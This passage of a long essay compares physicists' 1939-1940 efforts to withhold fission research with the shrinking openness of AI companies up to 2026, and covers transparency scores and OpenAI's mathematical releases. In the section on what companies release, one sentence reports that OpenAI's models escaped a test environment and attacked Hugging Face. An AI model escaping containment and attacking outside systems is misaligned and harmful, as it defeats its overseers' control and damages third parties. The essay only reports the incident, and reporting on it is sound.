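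He grants that the opposite instinct can seem reasonable to people who, like him, fear AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons. Others argue, with good reason, that a few actors are easier to oversee. An inspector can get to know three companies and their staff. A government that wants a precaution adopted can call three chief executives and will know which of them refuse. Lambert gives another reason, though he wasn't arguing for concentration. Atomic materials give off radiation that instruments can detect, whereas training a powerful model looks from outside much like any other heavy use of computers. Overseers who can't detect the activity at a distance have to know in advance where to look, which is far easier when the list is short.

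But a short list of laboratories helps an overseer only if it has the authority to enter them and the expertise to understand what it finds. Concentration makes that expertise harder to get. When a few companies employ many of the best researchers, as Konwinski says they increasingly do, a regulator has to recruit from the firms it regulates or rely on what they tell it. Each company also becomes harder to replace, so an official might hesitate more to close an unsafe laboratory if it is one of three than if it is one of fifty.

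Konwinski proposes a research commons, in which universities, companies, philanthropists and the state would give independent scientists access to compute and strong models. He admits that it wouldn't match the budgets of the largest private laboratories, but hopes that scarcity would push its members towards methods the companies overlook. There is some precedent in the 1930s, when a poor laboratory discovered fission while the richest one was busy building a larger machine. Training of the largest models would remain about as concentrated as it is now, but the commons could provide outsiders who know enough to check the companies' work. Those who favour a small number of developers need such people as much as Konwinski does.

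## How physicists came to withhold uranium research, 1935 to 1940

In March 1939 only two groups, one in Paris and one at Columbia University, were measuring the neutrons that fission releases. Leo Szilard, a member of the Columbia group, tried to persuade both to withhold their results from publication. Even with only two groups to persuade, he had failed by mid-April. American physicists did stop publishing on uranium in the summer of 1940, although more laboratories had taken up the work by then and no government had told them to stop.

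### A secret patent

Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew of fission. He looked for an element that would release two neutrons for each one it absorbed. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked unstable only because the published mass of helium was wrong. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent on the idea. He later assigned the part on chain reactions to the British Admiralty, and it remained secret until 1949.

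It is uncertain what Szilard wanted from the patent. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) explained that he did not want the idea to become public, and that giving the patent to the government was the only way to prevent this. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, gave a different explanation in Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. He thought Szilard wanted attention, because military and technical officials would have to examine a patent that its inventor had declared secret, and one of them might pay for the research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, concluded in *New report*, its summary of Grace's 2015 study of Szilard, that the patent achieved neither aim. Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent on 21 December 1938, the same month that Hahn and Strassmann split uranium, and had to telegraph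 in January to cancel the withdrawal.

Leo Szilard first proposed secrecy among scientists in 1935. In a letter to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, he suggested that physicists share results in the dangerous area of nuclear chain reactions only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that many people would think this premature until it was too late. The leading British physicists were unreceptive. According to Weart, they thought the chain reaction unworkable, suspected that Szilard wanted to make money from his patent on it, and considered secrecy alien to science.

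The physicists who doubted Szilard were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. Wellerstein told Grace that the patent depended on a nuclear process nobody had observed, and that physicists who thought Szilard was a crank may have been right. Because there were no results yet in 1935, secrecy would not have required anyone to withhold one, but nobody could see what it would protect.

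### Ten per cent

Szilard heard about fission in January 1939 from Eugene Wigner, a fellow Hungarian who worked at Princeton. He expected the fragments of a split nucleus to give off neutrons, and he wanted to reach Fermi and Joliot, the two people most likely to expect the same. A fever kept him in bed for a week or more. By the time he recovered, Fermi had discussed the possibility at a private meeting in Washington.

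Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to tell Fermi that the matter should stay secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, he said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if we may die of it. This account comes from tapes that Szilard made about twenty years later, so the wording may be more polished than what was said, but the letters and cables of 1939 fit the outline.

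Fermi thought the cautious course was to play down something that would probably not happen, while Szilard thought it was to assume that it would. Most physicists were closer to Fermi. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, found that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939, but that nuclear physicists thought it too distant to examine closely and expected the next generation to build one, if anyone did.

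On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that some scientists in New York were worried about neutrons from fission, that a chain reaction might lead to very dangerous bombs, and that perhaps they should prevent publication. They had not decided anything yet, and he would cable if they did. He wrote partly because he had misunderstood a telegram from Paris, opened by a secretary at Columbia, that described Joliot's experiments as secret. Szilard took this to mean that Joliot was already withholding work on fission. Weart found that Joliot had barely begun such work, and it is not clear what the telegram was about.

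Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned his own uranium research and asked for help for an Italian refugee, but did not bring up secrecy. Joliot therefore heard about the danger from Szilard, who had no job, and not from Fermi, the most famous arrival at Columbia that year. Weeks passed without the promised cable, and the French team assumed that the New York physicists had dropped the idea of secrecy. On 18 March *Nature* printed the team's finding that fission releases neutrons.

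### The telegram of 31 March

Szilard and Walter Zinn had seen the same neutrons on 3 March. The Columbia physicists finished writing up their experiments on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. Soon afterwards Szilard, Fermi and Edward Teller met in Washington to discuss whether to publish them. Fermi wanted to publish, but Szilard and Teller were opposed. After a long argument, Fermi said that "this is a democracy" and accepted the majority's view, and the authors asked the journal to delay publication.

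Then they learned of the French paper. Fermi thought there was no longer any secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought that if Columbia withheld its results, Joliot would have to agree to do the same, since Columbia could otherwise read his work without revealing its own. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department, who took some time to make it.

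Szilard's friends did not wait for him. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré and a close friend of Halban's, signed a telegram to Halban on 31 March with a definite plan:

- Authors would go on sending papers to journals, which would record the date and so establish who had made each discovery first.
- The journals would delay printing until it was certain that no harm would follow.
- Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime.

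Weisskopf also cabled Patrick Blackett, a leading British physicist, to ask about *Nature* and the Royal Society's *Proceedings*. Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac at Cambridge that the matter was urgent, because Americans who held back would suffer if physicists elsewhere published. Blackett and Cockcroft quickly promised support. Bohr, who was visiting the United States, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that physicists could hide important results from military experts. He agreed to try anyway and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait, though he apparently did not post it at once. The Carnegie Institution's group promised to withhold future papers on the subject. The organisers also brought in John Tate of the *Physical Review*.

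That left the French, who cabled around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late" because the American press had already reported the Carnegie group's work. Szilard answered that the report concerned delayed neutrons, which were harmless, and that the Carnegie group had agreed to cooperate. Joliot replied that he favored publishing now.

### Why the French refused

The three Frenchmen later remembered a number of reasons, which Weart collected from testimony and interviews:

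- They thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They imagined a mass of several tons of natural uranium, and they were right that this would not work. Almost all natural uranium is uranium-238, and nobody had seriously considered separating out the 0.7% that is uranium-235.
- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle.
- They expected somebody to break the agreement and take the credit. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia department. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.
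- They hoped to develop nuclear power for industry, and might have trouble raising money for it if others published first.
- They doubted that manuscripts could circulate in four countries without reaching Germany and the Soviet Union, whose physicists surely understood the importance of chain reactions in any case.
- The news seemed to be leaking out in America already. They had probably seen the press release that wrongly presented their own discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie result.

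Ord (2022) observes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Fermi and Joliot had a conflict of interest, because both wanted to publish discoveries they had worked hard for. This is a fair point, but it does not fully explain the opposition to secrecy. Bohr doubted just as strongly that leaks could be prevented, and he opposed secrecy because he thought open science was essential to world progress.

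Pegram decided that Columbia should publish its results. According to Szilard, he did so because Rabi had mistakenly concluded that they were no longer secret. Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist at the University of Illinois, knew about them, but Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy. Weart adds that Pegram did not know how many others had agreed to the plan to withhold results.

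The Columbia papers appeared on 15 April. A week later *Nature* published the French estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. By 29 April German officials had held a secret meeting on fission. Soviet physicists also wrote to their Academy of Sciences around this time, possibly because of the French paper.

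Joliot's published estimate of the neutrons released per fission, which set off the alarm, was too high. Columbia's was lower, so the alarm might have been milder if the Americans alone had published, but it would probably still have come. Ord notes that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of learning of fission, and anyone who had thought of it had a reason to count the neutrons. If Joliot had agreed to wait, the European programmes would probably have started somewhat later.

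### The choice facing each group

Most of the people Szilard approached were willing to withhold their results if everyone else did. But a group that kept quiet while others published would lose the credit without keeping the findings secret. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome would be for the Paris group if it took the danger seriously and Columbia was its only rival.

| | Columbia withholds | Columbia publishes |
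|---|---|---|
| Paris withholds | 3: the secret is safe | 0: no secret, and Columbia gets the credit |
| Paris publishes | 2: no secret, and Paris gets the credit | 1: no secret, and they share the credit |

If Paris expects Columbia to withhold, it does better to withhold too, and gets 3 instead of 2. If it expects Columbia to publish, it does better to publish, and gets 1 instead of 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they doubt the others. If Paris thinks Columbia will withhold with probability *p*, withholding is worth 3*p* on average and publishing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Withholding is better only if *p* is more than one half.

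Keeping results secret becomes harder with each additional rival, since a single paper reveals the secret. If the French, who overestimated the competition, imagined twelve rivals, each 90% likely to keep its word, the chance that all twelve would do so was about 28%. With the one rival they actually had, it would have been 90%.

Szilard's plan included measures that would make withholding more attractive even to a doubtful group. A recorded submission date would let a group that withheld while others published prove when it had made its discovery. If this raises the 0 in the table to 0.5, Paris should withhold whenever *p* is above one third. The private exchange of manuscripts would discourage a group from publishing alone, because the others could stop sending it their results. If that also reduces the 2 to 1, the threshold falls to one fifth, and withholding makes sense even with a dozen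 rivals.

When Szilard raised secrecy with the US government later in 1939, he also proposed a fund to supplement the salaries of physicists who gave up publishing. He was responding to younger men at Columbia, who had objected that they still had to make their names. Such a payment makes withholding more attractive whether or not other physicists withhold their work too.

The French faced a somewhat different choice from the one in the table because they thought a bomb was remote. If keeping the secret was worth only 1.5 to them instead of 3, then without Szilard's measures they would do better to publish even if they were certain that Columbia would not. With recorded dates and private exchange, they should withhold only if *p* was above one half, which it would not be with a dozen rivals. A recorded date was also less useful to them than it looked, because they needed to impress people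 with money, who could not read a paper that a journal was holding unpublished.

The French physicists had little reason to think *p* was high. Fermi had not mentioned secrecy, and they heard nothing more about the plan for eight weeks after Szilard's letter. Weisskopf also overstated the agreement in his telegram, writing that the Columbia physicists had agreed to delay when Pegram was still undecided. A letter from Fermi and Bohr, sent before the first French paper, might have corrected the French view of how many rivals they had and how reliable those rivals were. It would have been harder to convince the French of the danger, because Fermi and Bohr did not believe in it either.

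### How the second attempt worked

War broke out in September 1939, and by the end of the year scientists in Britain, France and Germany were withholding work on fission along with anything else of even remote military interest. American physicists continued to publish. President Roosevelt had set up an advisory committee on uranium, under Lyman Briggs of the National Bureau of Standards, after Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilard had drafted. Szilard hoped the committee would also deal with secrecy, but it did very little.

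By then, Szilard's main scientific interest was a reactor moderated by graphite, a form of carbon. In a memorandum to Briggs, *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (Szilard, 1939), he proposed embedding 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide in about 100 metric tons of graphite. He could not predict whether it would work, because nobody knew how many neutrons carbon absorbed.

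In February 1940 Szilard finished a long paper concluding that such a reactor was probably possible, and sent it to the *Physical Review* with a request to delay printing. Weart treats this as the one step towards secrecy that was entirely in Szilard's power. Szilard also used the paper as a threat. He recalled that he and Einstein planned to let it appear unless the government both asked him not to publish and took some action, and Einstein wrote a letter to that effect which reached Roosevelt in March. The threat led to a committee meeting on 27 April. Briggs had first wanted to exclude Szilard and Fermi on the grounds that the subject was secret. At the meeting Admiral Harold Bowen suggested that the scientists might censor themselves as much as they thought necessary.

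Physicists had already begun to withhold individual papers. In late April Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back his doctoral thesis on neutron absorption in uranium, which was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had also just measured neutron absorption in carbon and found it very low. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, but he agreed not to publish it after Pegram asked him.

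In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper arguing that uranium-238 in a reactor would absorb neutrons and turn into a new element that was probably fissionable. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying that there was an official effort to withhold such work, though none existed. Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay his paper, perhaps more readily because he thought others were doing the same.

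This informal method worked only if Szilard heard of a paper in time. Nobody had warned Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, and on 15 June the *Physical Review* published their account of making neptunium, the first step in Turner's process. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was organizing a more systematic way to withhold papers. Szilard and Wigner had convinced him of the danger. As a new member of the National Academy of Sciences, he argued for censorship at a meeting of its National Research Council. The members appointed a committee on publications and made Breit the chairman of its uranium subcommittee. Without waiting for further instructions, he asked the editors of scientific journals to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His subcommittee circulated each paper by post, released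 the harmless ones, and kept the others for a small circle of researchers. Journals would eventually print the withheld papers with their original dates and an acknowledgement of each author's public spirit. The editors agreed. Within a few weeks the subcommittee controlled all American publication on fission, and no government official took part in its decisions.

Breit offered authors much the same terms as Weisskopf had offered Joliot, so the different outcome must have had other causes. The war had changed how physicists valued secrecy. Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but now felt that the country was in many respects on a war footing. France was collapsing as he wrote. Americans also had less reason to fear losing credit to Europeans, who had already stopped publishing, and Joliot's collaborators were on their way to England. Breit also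 made his proposal as a member of the National Academy, with a committee's backing.

The editors' part in the plan was also new. In 1939 the physicists had to agree among themselves, and any of them could change his mind. In 1940 anyone who wanted to publish needed an editor willing to ignore Breit, so a physicist who withheld his work no longer had to trust a dozen rivals to do the same. All these changes came within a few months, so we can't say how much each contributed, but it is hard to imagine the editors agreeing in peacetime. They had no authority over foreign journals, and complete silence was itself conspicuous. Ord mentions Soviet physicists who noticed when well-known names stopped appearing in print.

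### Carbon and the German reactor

The boldest claim for this censorship is Weart's suggestion that the course of the war might conceivably have been different if the American measurement of carbon had been in print. A good moderator absorbs very few of the neutrons it slows. Physicists express the chance of absorption as an area, called the absorption cross section, which Anderson and Fermi measured for carbon as 3.0 millibarns (mb), where a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg arrived at 7.5 mb, which seemed to rule carbon out. The Germans then relied on heavy water and never obtained enough of it.

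This assumes that the Germans gave up graphite because of a mistake. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading theorist, encouraged that view after the war by blaming Bothe. Ord also writes that the Germans never discovered their error. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this account in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, for which they translated the German reports and repeated the calculations with modern data.

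Bothe let neutrons spread through a sphere of graphite and measured the diffusion length *L*, which indicates how far they travel before something absorbs them. He then calculated the absorption cross section σₐ from

σₐ = 1 / (3*N*²σₛ*L*²)

where *N* is the number of carbon atoms in a given volume and σₛ is the scattering cross section, the chance that a neutron bounces off an atom. Bothe and the Americans both took σₛ to be about 4 barns. The modern value is 4.93, and because σₛ is in the denominator, using too low a figure made their results roughly a fifth too high. Bothe's graphite absorbed 7.7 mb by the modern calculation, and not the 9.2 mb he reported.

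To separate the carbon's neutron absorption from that of its impurities, Bothe burned some of the graphite, measured how many neutrons the ash absorbed, and subtracted that amount. But the main impurity was boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly and mostly escaped as vapour during the burning, so he attributed its effect to the carbon. Fermi's group did the same experiment that month and was also puzzled to find boron missing. Heisenberg later blamed air between Bothe's blocks, but Park and colleagues calculate that even 1% of air would have raised the 7.7 mb to 17.7 mb.

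Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen did find the boron in the graphite, measuring about seven atoms per million in April 1941. When the German army reviewed the whole programme in February 1942, its experts acknowledged the impurity but still rejected graphite, because they thought it practically impossible to purify further. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, had ended in January 1940, and its steelmakers were desperately short of coke of any kind. The Americans solved the problem in 1942 with an unusually pure coke from Pennsylvania, hotter furnaces, and a wartime priority order that took over a manufacturer's production.

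| Material | Absorption, corrected by Park and colleagues (mb) |
|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.2 |
| Graphite developed for the first reactor, 1942 | 4.1 |
| Graphite from the Speer company, Pennsylvania | 4.5 |
| Ordinary American commercial graphite | 5.2 to 5.5 |
| Siemens graphite, tested by Bothe | 7.7 |

Fermi's secret figure of 3.0 mb was also inaccurate. He had measured commercial graphite, which should have given a considerably higher figure, and when the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942 they got 4.9 mb. Fermi's figure happened to match Heisenberg's theoretical estimate of 1939, so publishing it would have given German physicists a number they already had from Heisenberg.

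It would still have meant more coming from an experiment by Fermi. Bothe might then have suspected his graphite rather than Heisenberg's theory, and the search for boron could have begun in 1940, when Germany was winning the war and the army was more patient. A Siemens manager told Heisenberg in 1947 that the company could have supplied some purer graphite in 1940, but Park and colleagues suspect he was thinking of heat treatment, which does not remove boron. Their argument is very strong for 1942, when the army knew about the boron and had no coke to spare. For 1940, it makes Weart's suggestion unlikely but still possible, because the Germans would have needed a new source of pure coke as well as the right number.

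According to Ord, Soviet physicists published the moderating properties of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the paper apparently went unnoticed in countries that could have used the information. This is only a partial test of whether withholding research mattered, because a paper by Fermi would no doubt have had more readers.

The secrecy hindered Britain, America's future ally. British scientists had also mismeasured graphite, and Joliot's colleagues brought their preference for heavy water with them to England, so the British considered carbon an unlikely choice until the Americans told them otherwise.

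### What Szilard achieved

Withholding Turner's paper had less effect on Germany than Szilard might have hoped. German physicists worked out the plutonium route in July 1940, about two months after Turner. Ord thinks nobody who needed McMillan and Abelson's article noticed it at the time, but it appeared only a month before the Germans worked out the route, so it may have helped them.

Grace's overall estimate is modest. In MIRI's summary, Szilard caused physicists to withhold many sensitive results and probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. The delay may not have mattered much, because the German programme fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. This seems about right, and the work of Park and colleagues makes the likely delay even smaller. But the summary is misleading when it says the secrecy effort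 largely ended with Joliot's refusal, since physicists withheld the reactor paper, the carbon value and Turner's article the following year.

Wellerstein told Grace that the campaign was Szilard's most important contribution, ahead of the patent and the letter to Roosevelt, because it got physicists to think about security and create their first serious system for reviewing publications. The government kept the system when it took over fission research, and it later became part of the Manhattan Project's secrecy. The physicists who set it up had expected it to be temporary.

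## Why AI companies publish less than they did

In 1940 Breit's committee decided which uranium papers all American physicists could publish, whereas each AI company decides for itself what to publish. Between 2019 and 2026 the largest American AI companies stopped publishing most of the details they once put in papers. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish, but by 2023 it would not disclose the size of its best model.

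### From GPT-2 to Muse

OpenAI's first well-known decision to withhold something, in February 2019, was mild. It published a paper giving the size and general design of GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs, but withheld the full model's weights because it feared that people would use them to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected that it wanted attention.

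Four years later, OpenAI withheld far more. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason then, but that he expected safety to become the more pressing one. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly.

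Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017. In his Interconnects essay, Nathan Lambert reported hearing that Google was absorbing its transformer projects into Gemini, its main family of models. He thought this left a gap in the literature, because Google had often tested other people's findings and included academics in its projects. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former staff, that Google DeepMind now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and required researchers to persuade several colleagues before publishing.

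Meta stayed open longer. It let people download its Llama models from 2023, and in 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that this was good for the world and for Meta, which did not make its money by selling access to models. A year later he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released. In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama with Muse Spark and did not release its weights, though it still released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, that August.

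### What the companies release now

A company can be open about one part of its work and silent about another. In late 2026 the practice of the leading American companies is roughly this:

| What a company could disclose | What the leading American companies release |
|---|---|
| Weights | None for their strongest models; OpenAI, Google and Meta have released weaker ones |
| Training data | A general description of the kinds of source |
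| Methods | Outlines, usually without the model's size or the compute used |
| Test results | Long safety reports at launch, based largely on tests the company chose |
| Incidents | Reports on some, occasionally with outside investigators |

Test results and incidents are the areas where disclosure has grown. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The company let two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate and publish what they found. The findings embarrassed OpenAI. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) says the company had missed several chances to notice the behaviour, the first in late May. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet.

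In November OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models and publish reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, gives the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo to protect its intellectual property. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Readers of Apollo's reports should at least be able to see where information has been left out, which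 was not possible with the GPT-4 report.

A team led from Stanford University compiles the Foundation Model Transparency Index to measure how open AI companies are. Each company is scored on 100 yes-or-no questions about its main model, with one point for each item it discloses. In the first edition, 32 questions covered what went into the model, such as data, labour and compute; 33 covered the model itself, including its size, abilities and risks; and 35 covered how people obtain and use it. The third edition, published in December 2025, scored 13 companies. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

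| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Part of the latest fall comes from changes to the index. The team rewrote many questions for 2025 and scored some secretive companies for the first time. High scores were still possible under the new questions, since IBM rose from 64 to 95. Meta's score fell partly because it published only a blog post and a short summary document for Llama 4, after publishing a long technical paper on Llama 3. The index counts disclosures without weighing their importance or danger, so it can show that companies became less open but not whether they were right to.

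Chinese developers are more open about methods and weights than their scores suggest. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both let people download their models. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model in December 2024 gave most of what OpenAI had left out for GPT-4: 671 billion parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text, and about 2.8 million hours of computing on a named type of chip. In September 2025 the company published the training method of DeepSeek-R1 in *Nature*, after peer review. It didn't release the training data for either model. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have continued to release weights in 2026, partly for commercial reasons, since a company with fewer customers and less computing power gains users and outside improvements by giving its model away. Because these developers publish so much, an American company can no longer assume that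 a method will stay secret if it doesn't publish it.

### Safety or competition

When a company cites both safety and competition as reasons for withholding research, as OpenAI did in 2023, its statement doesn't show which reason was decisive. Its handling of particular findings is better evidence. A company that cared only about safety would publish profitable methods that endanger nobody and warn its rivals about dangers it found, whereas one that cared only about competition would keep those methods secret and warn rivals only when silence might hurt its own business.

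Many findings are both profitable and dangerous, which makes it hard to tell whether a company withheld them for commercial or safety reasons. Publishing a better way to train models helps competitors. It also helps people who want to build a model without safeguards, which is a risk if strong models are dangerous. The evidence about companies' motives is clearest for findings that are only profitable or only dangerous.

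OpenAI seems to have withheld GPT-2's weights mostly for safety reasons. It published the method, which would have been useful to competitors, but held back the weights because they could have been used to produce spam. It also gave a few outside research groups access to the withheld model to study misuse. Critics had some reason to suspect a publicity stunt, since the announcement got more attention than an ordinary release would have, but a wish for attention doesn't explain why OpenAI released the full model nine months later.

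Google DeepMind's publication rules seem to be motivated mostly by competition. A six-month delay helps a company a great deal when its rivals release new models several times a year, but a dangerous method will usually be just as dangerous six months later. The Financial Times also reported that the company had blocked a paper that made Gemini look bad compared with a rival. Blocking it would protect the company's reputation but wouldn't make anyone safer. The motive is less clear in another case. Some staff told the newspaper that the company had stopped a study of weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile. A person close to the company denied that it blocks security research and said that it gives the affected firm time to fix the problem first. If so, DeepMind was sharing a dangerous finding with a rival, which is consistent with a safety motive.

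OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for misbehaviour in the summer of 2025, and both published the results. This is good evidence that competitors will share warnings. They gave up little by doing this, since the models were already on sale and neither company had to reveal how it trained them.

### The mathematical results of 2026

OpenAI's work in mathematics removes some of this ambiguity, because most proofs pose no danger. It also shows that competition can lead a company to publish quickly as well as to withhold results.

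In May 2026, OpenAI shared a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. Outside mathematicians examined it and wrote their own reflections. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that one of them, Thomas Bloom, wrote that people still played a vital part in digesting and improving the proof. In August, OpenAI described a selection of ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

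On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which a private foundation offers a million dollars each. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The proof came from an internal model that nobody outside the company could use. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI said it had run the model on the prize problems, spending millions of dollars on computing, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them.

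A dispute over credit started immediately. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge had been working on the same problem and had put all their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. Smithsonian magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that Buckmaster asked OpenAI's staff whether the model had seen the drafts. They told him that it did not look up user data, but when he asked again about training, he got no answer. OpenAI denies having used the work. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) says the two men alleged that OpenAI took their ideas, but Buckmaster wrote that he was not accusing anyone and did not know whether it had. He had no way to check, because OpenAI does not publish its training data. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the broader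 question of whether researchers can safely use these tools on unpublished work.

Mathematicians had already objected to this style of announcement in June, when the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warned that results are harder to evaluate properly when they are announced in press releases and blog posts without a research paper. After the Navier–Stokes result, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a letter of protest.

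OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they set up an independent one instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. AGMAI has nine unpaid members and no power over any company's decisions. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026), one of the nine, wrote that members had signed nothing limiting what they could say in public, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements". The group's task was urgent because OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, posted on 21 September, that its model had solved more than 100 open problems, but gave no details of them.

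AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. It published its advice on 29 September in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). OpenAI released the results a week later. It followed some of the group's advice and said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on it.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
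|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | Called it important to continue |
| Deposit results in a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own page on GitHub and said it was still exploring alternatives |
| For each result, name the model and give the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time and the cost | Gave ten summaries of reasoning and estimates of computing, and called the model "an internal frontier model" |
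| Put proofs into a form a computer can check, as far as possible | Did so for many and promised more |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on attempted problems |
| Cite earlier work and write readable proofs | Promised improvement in later releases |
| Fund efforts to understand the results, through existing non-profit institutions | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

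The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems. The newsletter writer thezvi reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on very roughly one in eleven. He also noted that OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

Some mathematicians were delighted. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person would have won a Fields Medal at once for the result related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Others objected to the whole project. The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), called the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.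 Terence Tao, one of the most prominent living mathematicians, published the statement as a guest post on his blog.

AGMAI took a position between the two. It called the release the beginning of the process of human understanding, not its completion, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. At a Harvard meeting later that month, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry discussed how the profession should adapt. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends lasting partnerships with companies if mathematicians guide them.

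The objection to secrecy is stronger than the objection to quantity, because nobody can assess a result that a company has announced but not shown. A mathematician can ignore an unreadable paper. The ACS article quotes one who would have put a manuscript on his favourite problem "straight into the bin".

### The proof that OpenAI handed to five physicists

Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI announced results in three fields on 26 October and released each in a different way.

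- In mathematics, it published a proof about the behaviour of waves and left researchers to explain it.
- In computer science, it published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that certain problems have no fast method of solution. It also asked a group of experts to write an explanation. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, had proposed the hypothesis in 1999.
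- In physics, it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, rests on a consistent foundation. It gave the text only to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross.

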